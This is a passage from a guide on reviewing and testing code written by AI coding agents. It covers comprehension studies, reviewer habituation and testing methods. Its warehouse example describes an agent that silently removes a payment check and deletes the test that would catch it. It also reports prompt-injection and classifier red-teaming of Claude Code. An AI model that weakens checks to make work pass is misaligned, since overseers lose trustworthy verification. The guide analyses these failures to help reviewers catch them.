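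The largest experiment examined the code rather than the people who wrote it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2026) published their analysis plan in advance and recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a program, with or without AI, and other developers then extended the result. The developers who took over found AI-assisted code neither systematically easier nor harder to work on. An earlier version, *Echoes of AI* (2025), left the study of cognitive debt to future work.

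This is compatible with the losses in the other experiments. AI-written code may be no harder for a newcomer than any other code, while the person who submits it knows less about it than authors used to know about their own code. A team that expects to question the submitter loses some of that knowledge even if the code is excellent.

Balepur and colleagues found both effects in one group of students. In a second task, all 54 students had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, to their page without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier did about as well as those who had used the chatbot. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, and weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between the two groups because the researchers did not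 randomly assign students to high or low comprehension.

The experiments share some limits. They used small programs and models well behind those that companies now use. In three of the experiments (Balepur et al., Martin-Lopez et al. and Qiao et al.), all or most of the participants were students. Oertel et al. point out that a stronger model could change the result in either direction. It leaves people with less to correct, so they may engage with the code less, but its code may also be closer to what they expect.

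### Habits that went with better understanding

The AI users in these experiments who understood their code well tended to work differently from the rest. Qiao and Haque compared the eight participants who scored highest after using Copilot with the other seven. After writing some of the code, the higher scorers went back to look at it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24% for the others.

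Among the students with agents, the seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let edits through by typing the next prompt averaged 62%. Students who rewrote the requirements as technical instructions, naming the page element they wanted and where it should go, also averaged higher than those who pasted in the requirements (74% versus 65%). Oertel and colleagues likewise found that participants took longer to find errors if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts or kept more of the model's code unchanged. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more on the quiz, and those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

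These findings don't prove that changing a habit improves understanding. Better programmers may check more, and the students who accepted edits file by file had the strongest background scores. Balepur and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for background, but with very few people in each group. Even the file-by-file students scored below the chatbot users' average of about 84%. For a function that handles payments, an engineer may have good reason to write the critical part by hand. Seven of the participants interviewed by Oertel and colleagues took a milder approach, asking for only small pieces of code at a time.

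### Purpose, alternatives and predictions

Before a reviewer starts on a change, the submitter can answer a few questions in the pull request, looking at the diff but not using the agent. What is the change for? What other solutions did the submitter consider, and why did they reject them? What would happen with an unusual input, or without a particular line that the reviewer chooses? In the standard tier, written answers are enough. In the close tier, the reviewer should also ask at least one question in conversation, because an agent can write all the answers in the pull request.

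The experiments best support asking about purpose and alternatives. Agent users and chatbot users differed in how they answered questions about purpose, and the loss that Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured appeared in answers to questions about reasons. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends that authors name their design decisions and the alternatives they ruled out in the pull request, where later maintainers can also find them.

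There is less evidence for asking submitters to predict what a change will do. The students with agents predicted the effect of a change as well as the others did, and Copilot made no significant difference to answers about removing code. Balepur and colleagues suspect that their multiple-choice questions may have been too easy. Predictions are still worth asking for because they are easier to check than design reasons. If the submitter predicts what deleting a line would do, the reviewer can delete it in a test copy of the system and see what happens.

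The shop's change to its payment settings cut the timeout from 30 seconds to five and raised the number of retries from zero to three. The table gives two sets of answers from a submitter about this change.

| Question | Weak answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | It makes payments more robust and stops the page hanging. | The shop waits up to 30 seconds for one answer from the payment company. It will now make up to four attempts of five seconds, so the customer sees a result or an error within 20 seconds. |
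| What else did you consider? | The agent followed best practice. | Five seconds with no retries, but then one dropped connection would lose a sale. Ten seconds with three retries, but 40 seconds exceeds the web server's 25-second limit, which is in its configuration file. |
| What happens without the retries line? | The shop stops retrying. | The payment program falls back on its built-in default of two retries. To turn retries off, the file has to say zero. |
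| What could go wrong? | Nothing. All the tests pass. | If the company needs eight seconds, all four attempts fail and it could charge the customer four times. It ignores repeats that carry the same order number, and one order sent twice to its test system produced one charge. Its limit on requests per minute is still unknown. |

Anyone could have written the weak answers after a glance at the diff, and most of them would fit almost any change that adds retries. The third weak answer is wrong, and a reviewer could find that out in a minute by deleting the line in a test copy. The adequate answers depend on the web server's limit, the program's default and how the company treats repeated orders. These facts are outside the diff, and the reviewer can check each of them.

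In the adequate answers, the submitter also admits not knowing something. A submitter who says they don't know the limit on requests per minute gives the reviewer a specific question to settle before release. Teams should not treat this as a failure, or submitters will learn to make up answers. But a submitter who can't say what the change is for should withdraw it and either work out its purpose or ask the agent for something simpler.

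### Why the agent's own description is not enough

An agent can easily answer these questions, and many submitters will be tempted to paste its answers into the pull request, but they may not absorb them. The agent in the tic-tac-toe experiment summarised its work and showed every edit as a diff, yet its users still scored lower on the experiment's questions. Pasting in an explanation does not ensure that the submitter understands the change well enough to answer a reviewer's questions or to use that knowledge during an outage.

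A description can also leave things out. One student told Balepur and colleagues that the agent would make changes in unexpected places or even destroy working functions. Another student's agent added styling the task did not require. A Copilot user complained that it provided whole functions without discussing what it had changed. These are individual complaints, and the researchers did not count how often a description failed to match its diff. Balepur and colleagues leave it to future research to make summaries faithfully cover every change.

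The submitter can match every changed line in the diff to something in the description. A line with no match was either left out of the description or changed without anyone requesting it, and the submitter should explain the change or remove it. This catches undisclosed edits, but not a description that mentions every line and is wrong about what one of them does. The submitter has to run the code to find that kind of error.

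The agent's stated reasons need different treatment. If the agent writes that it chose four attempts of five seconds to stay within the web server's 25-second limit, it may have used that limit to make the choice, or it may have produced the reason afterwards. The experiments on comprehension did not test whether a model's stated reasons match what drove its output, so they don't show how often the two differ.

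The submitter can check the part that matters most to the shop, which is whether the limit exists and is 25 seconds. If it is, that is a good reason to keep the setting, whatever led the agent to choose it. The submitter can then record the limit as their own reason and note where they found it. If there is no such limit, the description contains a false claim, and the submitter should doubt the rest of it. An agent's account is useful as a list of claims to check, and the submitter should put forward only the ones they have confirmed.

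### What the check costs

Suppose a submitter needs 30 minutes to prepare answers for a close-tier change and ten for a standard one. The shop has ten close-tier and 40 standard changes a week, so the check takes submitters 11 hours and 40 minutes a week in total, or about 47 minutes each if the same 15 engineers submit all the changes. Reviewers would spend a few extra minutes reading the answers but should save some of the time they now spend asking submitters questions.

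Explaining a change takes a lot of time compared with what AI saves on a small task. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants took about 14 and a half minutes to produce a function with the assistant and nearly 25 by hand. A ten-minute explanation would use up that saving. Weaker understanding when using the assistant added only 30 seconds to the search for errors, though participants also missed more of them. A team therefore has little reason to demand an explanation for low-risk changes, and submitters in the shop's automatic tier need not write one. The case for the check is stronger when a misunderstanding could result in a customer being charged four times. But no experiment described here tested whether explaining a change before merging prevents faults after release, so the benefit is inferred from the measured loss of understanding.

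A regular check may also reduce that loss, because submitters would know to expect questions. Most participants in the tic-tac-toe experiment did not expect to work on their code again, and Oertel and colleagues concealed the comprehension test so that people would not study for it. They cite three experiments, with 172 participants each, in which people handed part of a task to an external aid and then did worse on a surprise memory test. When participants were warned about the test, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid. Those experiments did not involve programming, so a team can't count on the same effect.

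An easier option is to ask submitters to rate how well they understand the change. In both experiments that compared ratings with results, people who rated their understanding higher tended to perform better. But in the study by Oertel and colleagues, 18 of the 33 people who rated themselves gave their hand-written and AI-assisted code the same score. The participants also had no reason to exaggerate, whereas an engineer who wants a change released today does. A low rating is probably worth acting on, but reviewers should still ask the questions when the rating is high.

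Teams could also automate some of the questioning. Martin-Lopez and colleagues had a model write their questions because interviewing every participant would have taken too long, and Balepur and colleagues warned students that generating the questions could take a minute or two. The researchers could prepare for known tasks, but nobody has an answer key for a new change to a live system. A question drawn only from the diff is unlikely to reveal that the refund program reads the same file.

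### Tools meant to preserve understanding

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested adding a diagram to the programming tool, beside the conversation with a coding agent, to help developers understand the project. The diagram divides the project into up to about eight parts, labelled by what they do, with arrows showing how they work together. Parts blink while the agent reads or edits their files, and those it has changed stay highlighted until the developer's next request. For the online shop, such a diagram might show that payments and refunds use the same settings, which the two-line diff does not show.

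Sixteen developers made three successive changes to a project with the same agent, eight with the diagram and eight with the conversation alone. Everyone completed the tasks, and the two groups scored similarly on the main comprehension test. The developers with the diagram better understood how parts of the project related to each other and worked at a steadier pace. They also reported higher mental demand, lower effort and less trust in the agent. Chou and colleagues conclude that the tool can support comprehension, but similar main scores in two groups of eight are weak evidence for that. Lower trust may be healthy in someone deciding whether to accept a change, though the experiment did not test whether those developers rejected more bad changes.

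Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, draws the diagram from the project's files, so a missing arrow could mislead a submitter just as an incomplete description could. Simpler tools put help next to the code. Qiao and Haque contrast their own result with an earlier study in which AI did help people understand new programs. That study tested Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Chou and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the parts of generated code that were likely to need editing led to faster and more targeted corrections. Highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned a low probability did not help.

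## Reading the change, and why reviewers approve what they cannot explain

A reviewer can learn from the submitter's answers what a change is supposed to do, but still has to read the diff to find out whether it does that and what else it does. Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, which is rarely the best order for understanding them.

Suppose that some of the online shop's orders go missing because the warehouse's computer answers slowly. An engineer asks a coding agent to resend any order the warehouse doesn't acknowledge, and the agent produces this diff:

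```
  def send_to_warehouse(order):
-     if not order.paid:
-         raise NotPaid(order)
-     return warehouse.send(order.number, order.items)
+     for attempt in range(4):
+         try:
+             return warehouse.send(new_id(), order.items)
+         except Timeout:
+             log("warehouse timed out")
+     return None

- def test_refuses_unpaid_order():
-     expect_error(NotPaid, send_to_warehouse, unpaid_order)
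+ def test_resends_after_timeout():
+     expect_reply(send_to_warehouse, slow_order)
```

The old function rejected unpaid orders and sent each paid order once. The new function makes up to four attempts to send an order and stops when the warehouse responds. The last four lines are part of the automated tests.

### An order for reading

The reviewer should first work out the intent of the change from the engineer's original request, before looking at the agent's description. This change should repeat a message and leave everything else alone. A reviewer who has written that down can compare each part of the diff with it.

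Reviewers seem to rely less on descriptions when they think an AI system wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code review experience to rank eight review activities by the time each takes. Understanding the intent from the description ranked first for human-written changes but fourth for AI-written ones, behind reasoning about difficult logic, checking the tests and inspecting the surrounding code.

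The reviewer next checks the interfaces, meaning what other parts of the program pass to the changed code and what they get back. The old function either returned the warehouse's answer or raised an error. After four timeouts, the new one returns nothing and raises no error. If the checkout page shows customers a message that their order is on its way unless an error occurs, it will now show that message even when the warehouse never received the order. The diff doesn't show the callers, so the reviewer has to search for them.

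The reviewer then traces each value from its origin to its destination. The old code sent the order number, but the new code generates a new identifier for every attempt. If the warehouse uses that value to recognise repeats, it will treat four attempts at one order as four separate orders and may ship four parcels.

Error paths are the steps a program takes when something fails. As with the payment company, a timeout doesn't prove that the warehouse didn't receive the order, but the new code resends the order anyway. The log message also leaves out the order number, so staff can't tell which order to look for.

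Reviewers can easily skip deletions because the added lines make sense without them. Here the agent removed the payment check and put nothing in its place, so the shop will send goods to people who haven't paid. For every removed line, the reviewer should ask where the program now does that job.

All the tests pass because the agent deleted the one that would have caught the missing check. It added a test for the new behaviour, but no test covers an unpaid order. An edit to an existing test needs a justification in the original request, and nothing in the request justifies this deletion.

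The diff changes only 13 lines, but a hurried reviewer could sum it up as "sends the order up to four times" and approve it.

### Habituation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the reviewer's difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on people who supervise automated industrial plants. She observed that engineers automate a decision because a machine makes it better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. That person can't follow every decision in detail and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People also can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and operators who no longer do the work themselves gradually lose the skill they would need to take over. A reviewer has one advantage over a plant operator, because a diff doesn't change while the reviewer studies it. But someone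 who reviews dozens of sound changes in a row is also watching for something that rarely happens.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Habituation at the Gate* that reviewers of agent-written code become more approving with experience. They studied 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. They ordered the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The rise in approvals was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

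Growing leniency toward all changes is an unlikely explanation for the rise in approval of agent-written ones. Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of those and 30.7% of the agent-written ones. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and approval of agent-written changes was about ten points higher. The comparison is between monthly averages and doesn't follow individual reviewers.

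It is harder to rule out that the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the data received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time. If the code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. In their view, a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. But a careful reviewer would also comment less on better code, because it would have fewer problems to raise. Their statistical model attributes the trend to each reviewer's experience and not to the date, but a reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two are hard to separate. The study is good evidence that agents' changes became easier to get approved, but weaker evidence that reviewers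 were wrong to approve them.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting something that people ought to stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports such an experiment. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to use the agent on coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

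An improvement in the agent can't explain that fall, because every planted command was dangerous. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to be on their fiftieth prompt when it appeared, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers.

The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects, had little to lose, and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They judged single commands in the middle of other work, whereas a code reviewer has more to read but also more time, a description of the change and usually a colleague to ask. The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many faults code reviewers catch. The fall over a session is more relevant to code review, because it fits Bainbridge's account of what happens to attention when almost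 every case is harmless.

Anthropic published these results while defending a product change that replaced most permission prompts with a classifier, an AI system that blocks commands it judges dangerous. It reported in the article that the classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, but not how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same test. Two outside organisations also tested the classifier for Anthropic. Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with the classifier. Neither organisation repeated the comparison with people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

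### Too little time, and a good record

An overloaded reviewer may skip steps knowingly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and practitioners elsewhere describe similar increases in workload. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort claims from 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, then built a theory of how AI changes review. Many of the practitioners wrote that a growing queue makes reviewers skim, and that a long period of heavy reviewing makes them less willing to review well. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that these are opinions about causes. Some of the texts may also be AI-written.

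In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That includes waiting time, so the rise is consistent with a longer queue and doesn't show that anyone read more slowly. A team can partly distinguish workload from habituation by giving a reviewer fewer changes. A reviewer who was short of time should start reading more closely, while one who has stopped expecting faults may not.

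Trust based on a good record is more reasonable than either, up to a point. Suppose a reviewer has approved 200 of an agent's changes and none has caused trouble. If 1.5% of such changes were faulty, the chance of 200 clean changes in a row would be 0.985^200, or about 5%. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the fault rate is below 1.5%. That may be enough for corrections to a help page, but it still allows for about one harmful change in 67, which is too many for payments.

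The calculation also assumes that the next change resembles the previous 200 and that somebody would have noticed any faults in those. A perfect record on help pages doesn't show how an agent will handle payments, and a model update can change how the agent behaves. A reviewer who has stopped reading closely will also notice fewer faults, so the clean record may partly reflect the reviewer's inattention.

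### Code that reads well

Faulty human-written code often looks faulty. A programmer who misunderstood the task may leave confused names or a half-finished branch, and a reviewer can follow those clues to the mistake. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that AI-generated code lacks such clues because a language model produces probable continuations, so its mistakes look plausible too. The warehouse function has clear names, a tidy loop and a log message, but it ships goods to people who haven't paid. Rahman and colleagues asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 158 people who described them as harder, 46 mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. Missing knowledge of the project came up more often, in 64 answers.

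Telling reviewers that an AI system wrote the code might help, but the evidence is mixed. In an eye-tracking experiment, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), developers who knew this checked and repaired the code better than those who did not. Rahman and colleagues report that the experiment had only 28 participants. They also describe a larger experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no detectable effect. The developers did accept more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, although it would be sensible to accept less of what one finds hard to follow.

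Reviewers may approve a change without realising that they haven't understood it. Psychologists call people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the way something works the "illusion of explanatory depth". The original study, as Spinellis recounts it, tested how well students could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. He thinks the illusion could also affect people's understanding of algorithms and software design. He adds that reviewers are especially exposed to it, because they can approve an AI-written change that has passed its tests without ever discovering that they don't understand it, whereas a programmer modifying unfamiliar code usually finds out when the modification doesn't work. This is an argument by analogy, since Spinellis cites no experiment on code reviewers.

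A reviewer can expose the illusion of understanding with little effort by trying to explain the change in writing. "It sends the order up to four times" only restates the text. If the reviewer tries to write down what happens when the warehouse receives the first message but answers late, they will soon find out whether they know.

### The cost of refusing

Reviewers may approve a change even when they know they don't understand it. Requesting edits implies that the reviewer knows what to fix. A reviewer who has found no defect can only report confusion, which may look like incompetence and delays a colleague whose change has passed every test. If the reviewer approves the change and something breaks, the blame is spread across several people and an agent.

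The survey by Rahman and colleagues gives some idea of how strong this pressure is. They asked what people would typically do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in the time available. For a human-written change, 19.4% would block it and 19.8% would approve it and record the doubt. Most of the others would ask for specific evidence or another reviewer. For an AI-written change, 43.9% would block it and only 5.5% would approve it with a note. People may find it easier to refuse when no colleague wrote the code, although they may also trust the code less. The researchers didn't ask about embarrassment or pressure from colleagues, which are plausible causes that nobody in these studies has measured.

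### How often people review AI-written changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. In total, 84.0% had no visible human participation, either because they had no recorded review or because only AI systems reviewed them.

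Those figures reflect the repositories more than the agents. In repositories that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But about 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues also had to count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because their data can't distinguish a silent approval from no review.

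Neglect may also have been an early problem. In the 2,860 repositories that Agarwal and colleagues tracked, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By February 2026, when the tracking ended, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. They note that this runs opposite to the decline that Yu and colleagues reported. Both findings can be true, since more projects may require a review while each experienced reviewer puts less effort into it.

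Whether review became more independent depends on how you count the person who gave the agent its task. The table shows who reviewed the merged pull requests in an average project over the whole period. The shares with no review are higher than 12% and 14% because the table includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

| People who examined the change | Agent-written | Human-written |
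|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the submitter | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the submitter counts as an independent reader. By that measure, 65.5% of agent-written changes had an independent reader, compared with 48.0% of human-written changes. If the submitter counts as the author, the figure for agent-written changes falls to 25.4%. The lower figure is the better guide to safety because a submitter who asked for the change and wants it merged has the same blind spots about its purpose as any author, and the comprehension experiments suggest that the submitter knows less about the code than an author would.

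A few prolific contributors can also distort such averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Pull requests that showed signs of AI use were less likely than others to get a review from a second person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few people with many AI-written changes accounted for most of the gap.

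Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers approve AI-generated code without scrutiny. But the data leave out approvals made without comment, and some of the extra rounds may be instructions to the agent of the kind Duma and colleagues counted.

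### What reviewers say they require

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of reviewers said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, and 11.3% said they require less. The same reviewers answered matching questions about both kinds of change.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often suffices for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
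| Being able to reason through all critical cases is what most often suffices | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Unclear ownership would make me stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| A statement that somebody can explain and maintain the change is among the most useful things to receive | 16.3% | 33.9% |

More than half of these reviewers say they approve an AI-written change once they can reason through its critical cases themselves. By that standard, they would refuse an opaque change. But Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that what people say may differ from what they do, and it is impossible to tell from the repository data whether reviewers apply the standard. Some of the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted may have come from reviewers who reasoned through every case without writing anything down.

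A team can fix the problem of a missing owner. Reviewers in the survey were no more likely to ask for a named maintainer when AI wrote the change. They wanted somebody to state that they could explain and maintain it. The submitter's answers about purpose and alternatives should establish this.

### What an approval record can attest

An approval record shows which account was used to approve which version of a change, and when. If the team's tools prevent people from approving their own changes, it also shows that the approval came from a second account. It does not show that anyone read the whole diff, ran the code or could explain the change.

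The time of an approval can sometimes show that a reviewer didn't read a change properly, but it can never show that they did. If someone approves a 600-line pull request 40 seconds after it opens, they haven't read it properly. If they approve it after 13 hours, they may have studied it for an hour, or it may have just sat in a queue. Comments are better evidence when they would be hard to write without following the change. A reviewer who asks how the warehouse will treat four different identifiers has probably either traced the data or pasted in a question from an AI system.

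Teams can make the record more informative by asking close-tier reviewers to write two or three sentences on what they checked, what they ran and what they did not verify. An "I understand this change" checkbox would add little, because reviewers would soon tick it as automatically as Anthropic's testers approved commands. Even when reviewers write honestly, their sentences show only what they believed. To learn whether reviewers would catch a fault, a team has to test them, for example by planting known defects.

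### Smaller changes, plans, rotation and refusal

Smaller changes help reduce the complexity that led developers in Singh's experiment to accept faulty code. Reviewers also seem to want them, since 57.7% of those surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said size affects their initial trust in an AI-written change. But splitting a 600-line change into 20 pieces creates 20 approvals, which encourages habituation. Splitting can also hide a fault that appears only when the pieces run together. Teams should split changes by purpose, so that each piece does one thing a reviewer can state in a sentence. For example, a reviewer would probably have asked why the agent removed the payment check if that removal had been in its own pull request.

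Reviewing a plan before the agent writes any code is more promising. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. These figures don't measure how well people detect danger, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and a user may reject a plan because they would prefer another design. Still, they show that users of the same product object far more often to an approach than to a single step. A plan is short, and a user can reject it before anyone has worked on the code, which also makes refusing less socially awkward.

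A good plan for the warehouse change would have stated that every attempt carries the same order number. This would have given the reviewer a specific claim to check against the diff. The check would still have been necessary because the agent might not have followed the plan. Practitioners in the collection by Agarwal and colleagues also warn that people who review only intentions and architecture stop understanding how the code behaves, even if they pay close attention.

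Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent-written changes, but they did not test this. Rotation is unlikely to keep anyone fresh for long. The median reviewer in their study had done only 17 reviews. Under the tiers described earlier, people at the shop carry out about 70 reviews a week, or nearly five each, so everyone would pass 17 within four weeks. Rotation can also assign changes to people who don't know the files, and programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that reviewers who do know them give deeper feedback. A team could rotate among the few people who know each system, which would at least spread the knowledge. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second inspection when one person has approved many changes in a row. This takes little effort, and it applies whether the reviewer has stopped reading or the agent has simply done good work.

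The right to refuse an unexplained change makes it socially easier for reviewers to object. The team agrees in advance that "nobody has explained this to me" is a sufficient reason to withhold approval, and that the submitter must then explain the change, simplify it or withdraw it. Open-source projects have moved part of the way towards this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the survey, cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those 118 repositories, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use. Some projects also make the contributor responsible for understanding and maintaining the code. Reviewers in the survey said they were more willing to spend effort on an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project and an owner after merging.

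None of these studies tested whether such a right prevents faults. It could also slow a team down if reviewers used it to avoid difficult work. To limit that, the team can require the reviewer to name the part they can't explain, and bring in a second reviewer if the reviewer and submitter still disagree after a day. For the warehouse change, the reviewer would only have to ask what happens when the warehouse receives the same order under four different identifiers. If the submitter can't answer, the change should wait, even if every test has passed and nobody has found a defect.

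## Testing what the change does

A submitter who can't answer a question about a change by reading the code can often answer it by running the code. A team can learn a lot this way about a change nobody fully understands, but only about how it behaves on the inputs someone tries.

Suppose that the online shop charges 5 euros per kilogram for shipping, and that its pricing program crashes whenever a product has no recorded weight. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the crash, and the agent adds one line:

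```
  def shipping_fee(weight):
+     weight = weight or 1
      return 5 * weight
```

The program is written in Python, where `weight or 1` gives 1 if the weight is missing or 0, and otherwise gives the weight. The agent also writes two tests, one for a missing weight (expected fee 5 euros) and one for 3 kg (expected fee 15 euros). Both pass, but neither checks a weight of 0. The shop gives e-books and other digital goods a weight of 0 so that they ship free, and the new line charges customers 5 euros for each of them.

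### Reproducing the fault

Before testing the fix, the submitter should make the old version fail. They run it on an order that made it crash and check that they get the same error. Then they apply the change and run the order again. If the order now goes through, and the crash returns when they remove the new line, that line stops the crash. The submitter can establish this without understanding the rest of the program. If the old version doesn't crash, they haven't found the fault yet, and a successful run with the new version doesn't show that the change fixed it.

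Reproducing the fault also shows the submitter which data caused it. The failing order might contain a 20 kg table whose weight nobody entered. The fix removes the crash, which was the only sign of the missing weight, so the shop will charge 5 euros to ship the table instead of 100 and nobody will find out. A test can confirm that the fee is 5 euros, but somebody responsible for shipping has to decide whether that is correct.

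### Keeping the test

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. To catch regressions, teams keep their tests and rerun them on every later change. The submitter can turn the reproduced crash into such a test, so the team will know if a later change brings it back. A large collection of old tests is especially useful for checking opaque changes because it covers cases that earlier engineers cared about and current ones may not know exist.

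The collection has gaps wherever nobody thought of a case. Here is how the old and new versions behave at four weights:

| Weight | Old fee | New fee | Tested by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Crash | 5 | Yes |
| 0 kg | 0 | 5 | No |
| 1 kg | 5 | 5 | No |
| 3 kg | 15 | 15 | Yes |

Coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests, does not reveal the wrong fee for e-books. The test for a missing weight runs every line of the function, so coverage is 100% despite the error.

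### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, an engineer states a rule that must hold for all valid inputs, and a tool generates many inputs and checks the rule on each, so the engineer doesn't have to list them by hand. The engineer doesn't need to know how the function works, but does need a rule that is true and strict enough to catch errors.

One rule for the shipping fee is that a heavier parcel never costs less. The faulty version satisfies this rule, since it charges 5, 5, 10 and 15 euros for 0, 1, 2 and 3 kg. An engineer who chose this rule would miss the fault even if the tool tried a weight of 0. The faulty version breaks the stricter rule that each extra kilogram adds exactly 5 euros, because its fee doesn't rise between 0 and 1 kg.

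Even with the stricter rule, the tool finds the fault only if it tries a weight of 0. Suppose it draws whole-number weights uniformly at random from 0 to 999 and compares the fee for each with the fee for one kilogram more. Each draw has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing 0, so there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that 100 draws all miss it. The tool would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

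For this function, the tool could try all 1,000 weights. But if the fee also depended on 200 countries and 50 discount codes, there would be ten million combinations. For most programs, only a mathematical proof can cover every input.

Engineers therefore deliberately choose boundary values, the inputs at which the behaviour of the code, or the rule it implements, changes. For a parcel's weight, these include a missing value, 0, the smallest positive weight, a negative number, and the weights just below and above the carrier's 30 kg limit. Many tools try zero and empty text more often than they would if they picked inputs uniformly at random, but the carrier's limit isn't built into them.

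The diff helps the tester choose inputs. Each condition that a change adds divides the inputs into groups, and the tester needs at least one input from each group and one on each side of every boundary. The condition here is `weight or 1`, which replaces any value that Python counts as false with 1. Python's documentation lists 0 among those values, so a reviewer who looked it up would know to try a weight of 0, even without knowing that the shop sells e-books.

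### Comparing the old and new versions

In differential testing, an engineer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and examines every difference in output. The old version supplies the expected answers, so nobody has to write them down or state a rule. The versions differ at two of the four weights in the table. The engineer asked for the difference at a missing weight, but nobody asked for the one at 0, so the submitter has to justify that one or change the code.

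Past orders make good inputs because they contain cases that people forget. If 8% of the shop's orders are for digital goods only, the chance that 100 randomly chosen orders include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%, while the evenly drawn weights had a 90% chance of missing the same fault. Past orders are less useful for cases that haven't come up yet, such as the first parcel over 30 kg.

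The old and new versions can also agree and both be wrong. If the old program undercharged for heavy parcels, the new one probably does too, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

Some outputs, such as times and identifiers, change on every run, so engineers usually tell the comparison tool to ignore them. In the earlier warehouse change, that would have hidden the faulty identifiers. A team also cannot run two versions of a payment program against the real payment company without risking a double charge. It has to use a simulation, which behaves only as its author expected the real company to behave.

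Differential testing works best when a change should alter few outputs, as in a bug fix or a translation into another programming language. If a change is meant to alter most outputs, there are too many differences to examine one by one.

### Altering the code to check the tests

Passing tests are weak evidence if they would also pass on broken code. In mutation testing, a tool makes small alterations to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. If they still pass, none of them depends on the altered code. The first three rows below are alterations such a tool might make to the agent's function. An engineer would have to write the fourth by hand.

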